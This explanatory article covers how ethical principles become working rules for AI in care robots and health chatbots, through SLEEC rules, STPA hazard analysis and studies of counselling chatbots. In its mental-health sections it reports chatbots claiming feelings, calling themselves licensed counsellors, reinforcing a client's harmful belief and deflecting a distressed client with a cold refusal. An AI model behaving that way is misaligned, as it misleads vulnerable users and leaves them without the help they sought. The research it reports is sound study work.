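# Turning ethical guidelines into working rules for AI in particular fields

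## Principles, standards and rules: the terms explained

Turning ethical guidelines into working rules belongs to applied AI ethics and overlaps with software engineering. Engineers, ethicists, lawyers and people who work in a particular field try to describe good conduct in that field, then express it in a form that an AI system can act on. Most of the work concerns fields where a system's routine decisions affect people's health, safety or freedom, such as hospital triage, mental health support, home care, driving and the allocation of donor organs.

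### A fall at home

A care robot works in the home of an older person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its camera detects the person lying on the kitchen floor. The robot asks whether to call an ambulance, and the person says no.

Robots like this exist as prototypes. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes one that helps its user cook pasta and can call emergency support when it detects somebody on the floor. The refusal is realistic too. For *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, and 20 of those lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. In 141 falls, the person was alone, could not get up and had a call alarm, but in 113 of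 these they did not use it. One woman was wearing her alarm but did not use it because she feared being taken to hospital. She spent a quarter of an hour shuffling from the bathroom to an armchair so that she could pull herself up.

Two principles bear on whether the robot should make the call. Respect for autonomy counts against it, because the person has refused the call. Preventing harm counts in favour, because lying on the floor for a long time can cause pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia or pneumonia.

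Ranking the two principles does not help much. If autonomy comes first, the robot still has to judge whether this particular "no" is a decision or the confused answer of somebody who has hit their head. In English law, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires carers to assume that a person can make a decision unless somebody establishes otherwise, and an unwise choice is not enough to establish it. Anyone acting for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests. Putting harm prevention first does not settle the matter either, because a hospital stay can also be a harm, and Fleming and Brayne call older people's concern for their independence justifiable. There are also options in between, such as asking again in five minutes, ringing a relative or opening a call to a support team, and neither principle determines which to choose.

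Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, treat it as normal that principles identify what counts for or against an action, while the practical application has to come from somewhere else. Some critics go further and say that principles are too weak to guide AI at all.

Many sets of ethical principles for AI already exist. An expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the OECD and UNESCO have issued recommendations. Townsend and colleagues find that such documents tend to share four themes from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice). Some philosophers add a fifth, that a system's workings should be explainable. Agreeing on these principles solves little of the engineering problem. The developer of a robot that helps people dress cannot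 work out from UNESCO's phrase "human oversight and determination" when the robot should close the curtains. Calinescu and colleagues describe turning principles into working rules as a substantial job that developers have to repeat for each application. They regard the guidance written for single fields, such as the World Health Organization's on large AI models in health care, as still limited.

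### From principle to rule

A **principle** is a general ethical consideration that does not settle what to do in a given case. A **value-judgement standard**, which philosophers also call an "evaluative standard", is a field-specific test for telling acceptable from unacceptable conduct. An **operational rule** states such a standard in terms of things the system can detect and actions it can take. To turn a standard into a rule, developers usually need a **proxy**, something observable that stands in for a value. Townsend and colleagues use a person's assent as a proxy for autonomy because a robot with a microphone can detect a spoken yes or no, but not autonomy.

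Townsend and colleagues' example of dignity in adult care shows the steps. Dignity is the principle, and it applies in a courtroom or a school as much as in a care home. In adult care, it requires, among other things, respect for a person's social identity. Guidance from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care providers in England, turns this into a standard: staff should address people in the way they prefer. An inspector could spend a morning with a carer and judge whether the carer meets it. A robot needs more than this standard. Its developers might store the title the user gave at setup as the proxy, and add an operational rule that the robot uses that title whenever it speaks to the user. The robot then addresses its user as "Professor" or "Rabbi", which is the action Townsend and colleagues give.

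Each step from principle to standard to rule loses something. The stored title records what the user wanted on the day of set-up. A retired professor might want strangers to use the title but prefer a first name at breakfast, so a robot that always says "Professor" follows the rule but falls short of the standard. A robot could also get the title right every time and still fall short of the principle by leaving its user half dressed in front of a window. Townsend and colleagues accept this limit, saying of privacy that a set of rules can give practical substance to certain features of the principle without capturing all of it.

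One principle also produces many standards. For the same care setting, Townsend and colleagues conclude from the principle of dignity that a robot should keep personal information confidential, let people make their own tea if they want to, leave doors open so that people can move about, and help with religious dress. These standards can conflict, since an open door helps mobility but reduces privacy.

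Townsend and colleagues loosely call their evaluative standards "rules". A standard is worth separating from its proxy, because people argue about them in different ways. Users, carers and lawyers can debate whether a competent refusal should stop the robot from calling an ambulance, which is a question about the standard, without knowing anything about robots. Whether a microphone across the room can pick up a faint "no" is a question about the proxy that engineers can test.

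The choice of proxy can determine who gets help, as the fall detection on Apple's watch shows. If the wearer is moving after a hard fall, the watch shows an alert but does not call the emergency services automatically. If the wearer has been immobile for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown with an increasingly loud alarm, then makes the call unless the wearer cancels. The value behind this rule is presumably help for people who cannot call for it themselves, and immobility is the proxy. The proxy will fit many cases, but not someone who is writhing in pain and cannot use the screen, because the watch will keep waiting for a response.

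### Hazard, harm, risk and breach of duty

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. A harm is a bad outcome, such as spending a night on the floor with a broken hip. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as speech recognition that fails on slurred speech. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The same distinctions apply to purely software systems. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a hazard in which a language model's output encodes bias that disproportionately harms some groups, and rates the associated risk as critical where it could physically or mentally injure several people.

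*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how safety engineers identify hazards, then assess, control and monitor the risks, and also set an acceptable level of risk. Some of this work is measurement, but data about falls cannot set the acceptable level. Somebody has to judge how many unwanted ambulances are acceptable for each person found in time.

Harms are also harder to measure when they are not physical. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) use the 2016 edition of BS 8611, a British standard for robots (a new edition followed in 2023). The standard defines an ethical harm as anything that may damage people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment, and its definitions of ethical hazard and ethical risk follow the same pattern. They apply these definitions to an imaginary robot teddy bear. One hazard is that parents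 come to rely on the toy to mind their child. There are no agreed measures for such over-trust, so the assessors use their judgement to grade each risk as high, medium or low.

A breach of duty is a different kind of wrong because it can happen without any harm. Under *The Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014*, care providers in England must ensure the privacy of the people they look after, and CQC's guidance extends this to people who are asleep, unconscious or lacking capacity. If the robot found its user unconscious and half dressed and streamed video to the whole family, the provider running it would have failed in its duty, even if the user never found out and nobody was worse off. An assessment that listed only injuries and distress would miss this. Harm can also happen without a breach, for example if a robot properly respects a competent refusal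 and the person then catches pneumonia. A **domain risk** is a way in which an AI system can cause harm or breach a duty because of the field in which it is used.

### Obeying the rule and having the right rule

**Verification** is checking that a system follows its stated rules. **Validation** is checking that those rules express what people wanted. A system can pass verification and still fail validation.

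Calinescu and colleagues give an example of each from their care robot. An early version of its rule for falls required the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but not to call if the person did not assent. For verification, they consider a design in which the robot finishes its current task before responding to an emergency. An automated tool searches a model of this design and finds a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls too late. This breaks the rule, so the engineers have to change the design.

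Now suppose that they have done so, and the robot always obeys the rule. The user falls and loses consciousness. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot does not call for help, even though the emergency function was meant for exactly this situation. Making the robot more obedient would not fix this, because the fault is in the rule.

Another tool did catch the fault, by showing that no possible sequence of events ended with the robot calling help for an unresponsive person on the floor. But it could do this only because it could compare the rule with a written statement of the robot's purpose. If nobody had thought of the unconscious user, or if the people writing the rules had wrongly agreed that silence means no, the tool would have found no fault. Validation therefore depends on people who can recognise a wrong result.

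When a user lies still and does not respond, the watch calls an ambulance, but a robot following the early rule does not. The Cambridge study supports the watch's approach. Some people in the study chose not to use their alarms, but others could not reach them, and one pendant had stopped working after a power cut. Severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that predicted a long time on the floor. The comparison is loose, because failing to press a pendant differs from failing to answer a direct question, but the study still gives good reason not to treat silence as refusal.

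### Two kinds of system

Some AI systems, such as the care robot, have explicit control rules. The robot's developers write rules that name events, conditions and actions. A separate layer of software, which Calinescu and colleagues call guardrails, monitors those events while the robot is running and blocks or requires actions accordingly. Anyone who can read the rules can see what the robot should do, and developers can change a rule without retraining the whole system. But a rule that begins "when a person is on the floor" depends on a component that recognises people on floors. That component has usually learned from examples and sometimes makes mistakes, so the robot may follow the rule exactly while acting on false information.

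Standards have a less direct effect on language models, which produce text and now underlie most chatbots. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers or on answers that have received scores. The scores often come from a **rubric**, a list of criteria with points, which a **grader** (a person or another AI model) applies to each answer. The organisation that deploys the model adds written instructions. A standard can enter at any of these stages, but it does not work like a guardrail at any of them. An instruction to recommend urgent care for crushing chest pain makes that recommendation more likely but does not guarantee it, and an inspector cannot find a line of code that links the symptom to the advice. Evidence about such a system therefore comes largely from giving it test cases and scoring its answers.

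Many products combine guardrails with training. Calinescu and colleagues, for example, use the same rules as guardrails in their robot and to label which situations in the training examples comply.

### What the field of use supplies

A general principle has to fit every field, so it leaves out most of what a developer needs to know. Townsend and colleagues point out that the same principle may apply differently to a health care system and a loan approval system. In home care, for example, autonomy includes the freedom to refuse help after a fall, which has no equivalent in lending.

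Principles such as "respect autonomy" and "respect dignity" leave out, among other things, law and professional duty. The presumption of capacity and the privacy of unconscious people are more definite than anything a developer could deduce from those principles. Such requirements also vary by place. Calinescu and colleagues intend their robot for use in the European Union, where the AI Act and the data protection regulation apply, while in England the Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates care providers.

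The field also supplies typical cases, which can overturn a designer's reasonable assumption, such as that people who own an alarm will press it when they need help. In the Cambridge study, people who had alarms lay on the floor for over an hour after 38 falls, and in 37 of those cases they had not used the alarm. *Health Emergencies, Falls, and Use of Communication Technologies by Older People*, a later study of frail older people in deprived parts of Italy, cites other research with similar findings and gives reasons such as finding the devices intrusive or forgetting to wear them.

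The field already has people who know how to do the job. Townsend and colleagues note that a human carer helping somebody dress naturally asks permission first, closes the curtains and makes sure the room is warm enough. A robot will do none of these things unless somebody thinks to write them down, which is a large part of the reason for involving carers and users as well as engineers.

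## How the risks of a particular field are found

Published lists of AI risks range from "top ten" lists to catalogues with thousands of entries, as Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*. A health service that wants an assistant to ask patients about their symptoms cannot test for thousands of risks, most of which have little to do with symptoms. It has to work out which ones matter for this use, then look for any the lists leave out. Engineers do this by analysing hazards. Other researchers study professional codes, ask practitioners to try the system, or collect records of incidents and use.

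### Starting from the use

A foundation model is a general model that developers adapt to many purposes. Before such models, developers usually built one model for one problem, so assessing the model also meant assessing its use. Now the same model may summarise both film reviews and legal contracts. Piorkowski and colleagues, who work at IBM, note that a low rate of false summaries may be harmless for the reviews but serious for the contracts.

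Researchers have proposed four requirements for any method of picking out risks. It should consider each part of the system separately, including the data, the model, the prompt and the setting in which people use it. The system's use should determine which risks count. Each risk should go to the people who know the relevant part best, while they can still judge it. Finally, the method should make sense to people who know little about AI risks. The researchers have tried this early design on a small set of risks, and they admit that it is hard to define exactly how a use determines its risks.

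The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap because it sets general requirements for all high-risk systems. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that standards for individual fields should identify the risks relevant to each. For example, deliberate attacks on a system's input are a crucial concern for self-driving cars but may hardly matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

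Heidy Khlaaf made a broader version of this argument in 2023, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Many AI researchers use "safety" to mean value alignment, or designing a system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf objects that this only describes what people require of the system. In engineering, safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, including harm it does while meeting all its requirements. For example, a self-driving car might have to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement would forbid it to change lanes if this would make others travelling at legal speeds brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Similarly, a symptom checker could reduce unnecessary hospital visits and still send home people having heart attacks.

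The distinction is less clear than Khlaaf makes it. Developers could include "do not endanger other drivers" among the values the car should match, and the limit of two metres per second squared is also a judgement about what other drivers should have to put up with. Still, a team can show that its system does what the team intended without having looked for harms that nobody thought of.

Khlaaf argues that to find a system's risks, assessors first need to define its operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not do so on city streets in snow. Aviation authorities likewise certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf considers the overall risk of a general-purpose language model intractable to assess because the model has so many possible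 applications. Khlaaf recommends that assessors take one application at a time and work through combinations of its users, the routes by which harm could arise, the groups it could affect and the assets at stake. In Khlaaf's example, one hazard is that a skin cancer classifier misses cancers in patients with darker skin because its training data under-represents them.

An operating domain is harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a car. A car can detect from its location that it has left the motorway, but someone asking a general assistant for recipes can start describing suicidal thoughts in the next message. Much of the reported harm to mental health involves general-purpose chatbots that people use on their own initiative, without clinical oversight. If developers describe only the use they intended, their assessment will leave out many of the people at risk.

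### Severity, probability and broken parts

Once the domain is defined, assessors can rate each hazard. Khlaaf uses four levels of severity, from minor to catastrophic, and five of probability, from improbable to frequent. The skin cancer hazard gets the code 2B, which means critical and probable. The ratings help a team decide what to fix first, and the team rates each hazard again after fixing it. Khlaaf describes estimating the probabilities for AI systems as an open problem and leaves it to further research.

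Engineers have better figures for hardware. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through a system part by part, asking how each one could fail and what would follow. They can often measure how frequently a type of valve sticks. Even then, the estimates can be badly wrong. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes aircraft batteries whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

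FMEA suits AI less well because software fails due to its design rather than wearing out like a valve. Khlaaf adds that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Accidents can also happen when nothing has broken. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

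### A symptom checker analysed with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, looks for unsafe instructions as well as broken parts. It has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent. A loss can be anything that the people concerned value, including life, privacy or reputation. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances.
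2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back.
3. For each instruction, or control action, they ask how it could cause a hazard if somebody or something fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.
4. They work out why each unsafe action might happen, and why a safe one might not have its intended effect.

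For example, a symptom-checking assistant on a health service's website asks users about their symptoms and recommends a level of care, from rest at home to an ambulance. One loss is death or lasting injury. Another is that patients go without emergency care because it went to people who did not need it. The main hazard behind the first loss is that someone with an emergency has not been advised to seek emergency care. The diagram is small, since the assistant sends recommendations to the user and gets back only what the user types.

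Suppose a 58-year-old user reports chest pressure that spreads to the left arm. The analysts examine the advice to call an ambulance and turn each unsafe action they find into a constraint on the assistant.

| How the advice goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The assistant explains common causes of chest pain but recommends no care when the user reports possible heart attack symptoms. | The assistant must recommend an ambulance whenever a user reports possible heart attack symptoms. |
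| Given wrongly | The assistant recommends seeing a doctor this week when the user reports these symptoms. | The assistant must not recommend anything less urgent than an ambulance for these symptoms. |
| Given too late | The assistant asks 15 more questions before recommending an ambulance, although the second answer already described the symptoms. | The assistant must recommend an ambulance as soon as the answers describe these symptoms, before asking anything else. |
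| Withdrawn too soon | The assistant switches to advising rest at home when the user writes that the pain has eased. | The assistant must keep recommending an ambulance after the pain eases, until a clinician has assessed the user. |

The doctor's appointment is an example of **under-triage**, recommending less urgent care than the case requires. A test that compared the assistant's final recommendation with a doctor's would probably catch it, but it would miss the delay, because the final recommendation in that case is correct. A test that used only one message from each patient could not reveal the early withdrawal.

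In the fourth step, the analysts look for causes. The assistant may have misread the user's word "tight" as describing a cough. Or it may have given the right advice and the user ignored it, like the woman in Cambridge who did not use her alarm because she feared being taken to hospital. The first problem calls for a better question about the chest, while the second might call for an offer to contact a relative.

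The constraints still contain gaps that engineers cannot fill. Someone with clinical knowledge has to define "possible heart attack symptoms". Leveson and Thomas leave a similar gap in their example, where an aircraft's brakes must come on within "TBD seconds" of touchdown. Another error is to send people with colds to hospital by ambulance. A broad definition of the symptoms makes this more likely, while a narrow one risks missing heart attacks. STPA is a worst-case method that does not use probabilities, so it shows that both errors need controlling but not how to trade one against the other.

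Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. This claim needs some caution because they are promoting their own method and cite workshop presentations for some of these comparisons. But the checklist clearly makes people consider timing and withdrawal, which are easy to forget.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes language models as effective at going through such a checklist systematically, with engineers reviewing the results. AI-assisted safety tools also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to these tools and identifies, among others, a model call that nobody logged and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

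The larger weakness is in the first step, listing the losses. Every later step depends on this list, and a team of engineers may not know what a nurse or a therapist would put on it.

### What professional codes add

A profession's code of conduct can supply some of the missing entries. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the code of the American Psychological Association (APA). The code separates general principles, such as integrity and justice, from enforceable standards, a division similar to the one between principles and value-judgement standards. Under Standard 2.01, psychologists must work within the limits of their competence. Standard 3.04 concerns avoiding harm, and Standard 3.08 forbids exploiting people over whom the psychologist has authority.

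A researcher can go through the standards one by one, asking what the AI system would have to do to meet each one and how it might fall short. For example, psychologists whose patient has a problem beyond their expertise must either get the necessary training or refer the patient to a qualified expert. This suggests the risk that a chatbot keeps counselling someone it should have referred to a human expert, which would be a breach of duty even if the user recovered.

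Codes have gaps because their authors wrote them for people. They had no need for a rule against posing as a human being, and they could assume that a practitioner had a licence to lose. But a persona on the chatbot platform Character.AI calls itself a licensed counsellor and has had more than 40 million conversations, with a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page. The codes of different countries are broadly similar but not identical. Researchers also have to examine what a given chatbot does to find out which duties it breaches.

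### What practitioners noticed

From May 2023 to October 2024, Iftikhar and colleagues did this with seven peer counsellors and three licensed clinical psychologists. The counsellors came from an online support platform and had training in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people question unhelpful thoughts. They wrote instructions telling language models to follow CBT, then held 110 sessions in which they were the clients. The models included GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Each week the counsellors discussed what had happened and revised their instructions, while the lead researcher observed without advising them. The analysis uses 60 of these group discussions but not the sessions, which stayed private.

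To avoid putting real clients at risk, the researchers took public transcripts of sessions between clients and human counsellors, and had a model reply to the clients' words. The psychologists checked the model's replies in 27 of these simulated sessions for ethical violations and harm, and then gave interviews.

The researchers labelled the comments from both groups, starting with 41 labels and merging them into 15 risks. One of the researchers, a clinical psychologist, helped interpret the results in light of professional ethics. They arranged the risks in five groups and set out the relevant professional duties for each.

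| Group | Risks | Professional duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the client's lived experience | Standard 2.04: base judgements on scientific and professional knowledge |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Dominating the conversation; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; making clients doubt their own experience | Standards 3.04 and 3.08: avoid harm and exploitation |
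| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand or feel; posing as a companion | No numbered standard; guidance on the relationship between therapist and patient |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias | Standard 3.01: do not discriminate unfairly |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Relying on users to spot mistakes; handling crises badly; failing to recognise limits; abandoning the client | Standard 2.01: stay within the boundaries of competence |

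One of the simulated sessions shows how the researchers matched an observed behaviour with a practitioner's explanation of why it was wrong and the duty it breached. A client wrote late at night about feeling lonely and depressed. The chatbot replied that it could not provide the help the client needed, and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person. The client had been talking about rejection, and one psychologist saw the reply as a further rejection. A software tester might have passed the same reply as cautious. The psychologist wanted the chatbot to give a crisis line number and explain the limits of its training with compassion, and cited Standard 2.01 as the duty breached.

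Some other risks would be just as hard to find without practitioners. In another session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The model responded sympathetically about the pain of being seen as a burden. All three psychologists objected that this response had reinforced the belief, which a CBT therapist would have helped her question.

The evidence for the 15 risks is uneven. The counsellors expected that users who lacked their expertise would miss mistakes, but no such users took part. The gender bias finding comes from one counsellor's report that messages about female perpetrators were often flagged while those about male perpetrators were not, and the platform's moderation may have caused this, not the model. All three psychologists lived in the same country, and the platform specialised in CBT. The models are now at least about two years old, so the study is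 better evidence of what to look for than of how current chatbots behave.

Brown University's press release, *New study* (2025), said that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards, but Iftikhar and colleagues do not report how many of the 137 sessions contained each problem. A study of this kind also cannot establish how common the problems are among ordinary users. Reviews of single sessions may miss slow changes too. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users drifting towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point.

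### Deceptive empathy as a test case

All the practitioners in the study objected to chatbots that claim to feel warmth or empathy. In one simulated session, a client whose mother had died described keeping busy at work to avoid her feelings. The model called her a dear friend and said it could wholeheartedly empathise. Iftikhar and colleagues count such phrases as deceptive because the model has no self that could understand or feel.

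Khlaaf's severity table has no obvious place for this. It includes manipulation only where it may result in mental or physical harm. If the client felt comforted and slept well, an assessor using the table would have nothing to record. Khlaaf lets assessors add value-alignment properties to the operating domain but doesn't require them to. STPA could include it, because a loss can involve anything that people value. Losing "the user's accurate understanding of what they are talking to" would qualify, if somebody thought to list it.

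An assessor could also count deceptive empathy as a hazard because of its consequences. Several studies have found that people who see chatbots as human-like are more likely to become emotionally dependent on them. Most of this evidence is correlational, and if better studies found no such effect, the assessor would drop the hazard. The practitioners would still object, because they consider the pretence wrong in itself.

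Whether they are right is open to dispute. A user who knows that the chatbot is software may take "I'm sorry to hear that" as politeness, as they would in a letter from a bank. One of the counsellors also criticised replies about suicidal thoughts as cold, and the psychologist who objected to the late-night refusal asked for empathy and compassion. A ban on all sympathetic language would therefore create the coldness that the same study identifies as a problem. A better standard might allow the chatbot to acknowledge distress but forbid it to claim feelings, friendship or a professional licence. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that some chatbots have presented themselves as licensed nurses and therapists, which is much harder to excuse as politeness.

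### Records of incidents and use

Incident records can reveal problems that nobody predicted. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot, then suspended it five days later because it had encouraged unhealthy eating. Researchers collect incident reports, group similar ones and look for shared circumstances. Chung and colleagues (2026) did this with 36 cases of psychiatric harm reported in the media, including psychosis, self-harm and suicide. According to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, which summarises their results, severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents, and the time between first use and harm ranged from under 48 hours to several months.

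These cases come largely from journalism and have no systematic clinical verification. Reporters are more likely to hear about a death than about someone who stopped sleeping, and more likely to write about a famous chatbot than an obscure one. The age pattern could partly reflect which stories get covered. Some databases also add errors. The OECD incident entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) has an AI-generated summary of a study of 54,000 Danish patients, and its explanation of the classification says chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and even suicides.

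The research as a whole does not support such certainty about causes. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases and included 119 articles. Thirty-two were general discussions of possible harms, which together named 22 types. The review sorted these into five groups: psychiatric harms, harms to behaviour and relationships, harms to thinking and learning, failures in the chatbot's output, and problems of privacy and governance. Privacy came up most often, in 13 articles, followed by false information and bias, in 12 each. These counts don't measure how many users suffer each harm.

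Another 29 articles examined the use of chatbots for mental health support. In 18 of them, researchers mainly tested chatbots with invented or standard cases, and only two studied conversations with patients. Such tests show that a chatbot can respond badly to somebody in crisis, but not how often real users get these responses or whether they act on them. Diel and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet studied whether bad responses affect users' mental health. The one survey in this group suggested that ordinary users seldom encounter harmful content.

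The evidence is strongest that relying on a chatbot for a mental task can make people do worse on later ones, a harm that gets less attention in the news. A few experiments found this effect, although the findings on critical thinking conflict. It is unclear whether emotional dependence on chatbots causes mental health problems or results from them. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. Of the seven articles on "AI psychosis", in which chatbot use accompanies delusions, six were purely conceptual.

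In their review, Diel and colleagues looked only for harms, included articles that had not been peer reviewed and did not assess the quality of the studies. Their list of harms is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it gives no basis for judging whether chatbots do more harm than good.

A rate also requires a reliable count of users, and estimates vary widely. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports that anywhere from 3% to 70% of AI users use it this way. They settle on 27%, but caution that the sources define such use differently. The same number of incidents would give a rate per user about 23 times as high if the true share were 3% rather than 70%. OpenAI has estimated from its own data how many ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress, but these signs are not evidence that the chatbot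 caused the distress. A team estimating the probability of a mental health chatbot's hazards is therefore still largely guessing, and has better grounds for ranking them by severity.

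## Turning a principle into a rule with exceptions

Once a team knows what could go wrong in a field, it still has to write instructions that a machine can follow. One method for robots, developed largely at the University of York by lawyers, philosophers and engineers, is to write SLEEC rules. A **SLEEC rule** is a "when, then, unless" rule that expresses a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm for an autonomous system. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues set out how to derive these rules. In March 2026, Calinescu and colleagues described a longer process that also covers checking the rules and the robot's design, using the example of ALMI, the care robot that helps its user cook pasta.

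The work goes roughly in this order:

1. List what the robot can sense and do.
2. Choose the principles that bear on those capabilities.
3. Find a proxy for each principle and match it to a capability.
4. Write a simple rule, then add exceptions.
5. Look for conflicts and other faults in the whole set of rules, and revise it.
6. Build the rules into the robot and check that its design obeys them.

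A fault at any step can send the team back to an earlier one or end the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider ending the project a good outcome if the alternative is a robot that violates people's norms.

### What the robot can sense and do

A rule about something the robot cannot detect is useless, so the team starts with the robot's capabilities. The ALMI project worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose its robot's two jobs, helping with cooking and making emergency calls. The robot can call emergency support if there is a fire or someone falls.

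The team describes each capability as an event or a measure. An event happens at a particular moment, such as a smoke alarm going off or the robot placing a call. A measure is information the robot can look up at any time, such as whether the user is busy. Event names start with a capital letter (`SmokeDetectorAlarm`) and measure names with a lowercase letter (`humanAssents`).

A system's capabilities affect which norms matter. An infrared motion sensor may have little effect on privacy, for example, while a camera-based one raises more concerns. Norms can also require new capabilities. ALMI needed only a fall detector and a communication link to summon help, but the ethical frameworks the researchers consulted led them to add a way to check whether the user agrees.

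### From a principle to a first rule

Townsend and colleagues choose principles by starting with the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of seven duties, which includes keeping promises, justice and not harming others. They add principles from law, professional codes and local customs. They do not rank the principles, because they think a principle's importance depends on the situation. For ALMI's emergency calls, the relevant principles are doing good, avoiding harm and autonomy.

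The next step is to find proxies for the principles, such as spoken assent for autonomy. Townsend and colleagues recommend that users, carers, lawyers and engineers go through the robot's capabilities together and ask how each one could affect a principle. These discussions produce short preliminary rules, such as "when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them". What gives these people the authority to decide is a separate problem.

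The researchers write the rules in a small formal language that is close to English. Each rule has a trigger and a response. The trigger is an event, sometimes with a condition attached. The response can have a deadline ("within") and a fallback if the robot misses the deadline ("otherwise"). Exceptions follow "unless". For example, ALMI's mealtime rule is `when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`.

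Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for ALMI:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | It is the user's mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is occupied: remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | No exception |
| R3 | The robot detects a person on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent: do not call for 4 minutes |

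The exceptions in R1 and R3 are **defeaters**, stated conditions under which a rule stops applying, with or without a replacement action. Whether there is a replacement matters a great deal. In everyday speech, "open the curtains unless she is undressed" suggests that they should stay closed if she is undressed. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that this is only suggested, not part of the sentence's meaning. For example, someone can say that Ana will attend a meeting unless she is in Rome, then add that she may join remotely from Rome, without contradicting themselves.

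On this account, "unless" only removes a duty, so rule writers have to state any ban explicitly, as R3 does. If R3 had stopped at "unless the person does not assent", the robot would have been free to call even after the user refused.

### Which exception wins

Rules become longer as people find problems with them. The curtain rule above respects the user's autonomy, but a user who is getting dressed may lose privacy. Townsend and colleagues therefore add a defeater under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why if the user is undressed. They then check the new version and add another defeater. A refusal might badly upset the user, which would be a harm, so the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed. They suggest revising the rule until further changes would not increase anyone's confidence in it.

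Troquard and colleagues translate the finished rule into logic. Let *a* mean that the user asks for open curtains, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. The possible duties are to open the curtains (*o*), not to open them (*n*) and to explain why (*s*). The rule becomes:

(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "requires". If the user is undressed and highly distressed, the robot has to open the curtains, because the defeater about distress comes after the one about undress. Swapping the two defeaters would make the robot refuse. The order of the clauses therefore determines which value has priority, so moving a clause to make the rule easier to read may change what the robot does.

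Researchers disagree about how the order of defeaters works when there are several. In *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023), the last defeater whose condition is true determines the response, regardless of the earlier ones. Troquard and colleagues nest the defeaters, so that a later one applies only if the conditions of all the earlier ones are also true, though they mention that the other reading is possible. If *C*₀ is the trigger and *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are the defeaters' conditions, the response attached to *C*₂ applies under the nested reading only when *C*₀, *C*₁ and *C*₂ are true and *C*₃ is false.

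Both readings give the same result for the curtains, but they can differ for other rules. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use the nested reading for a robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. One of their rules applies when it is time to eat and the patient is not ready:

- The robot reminds the patient to eat.
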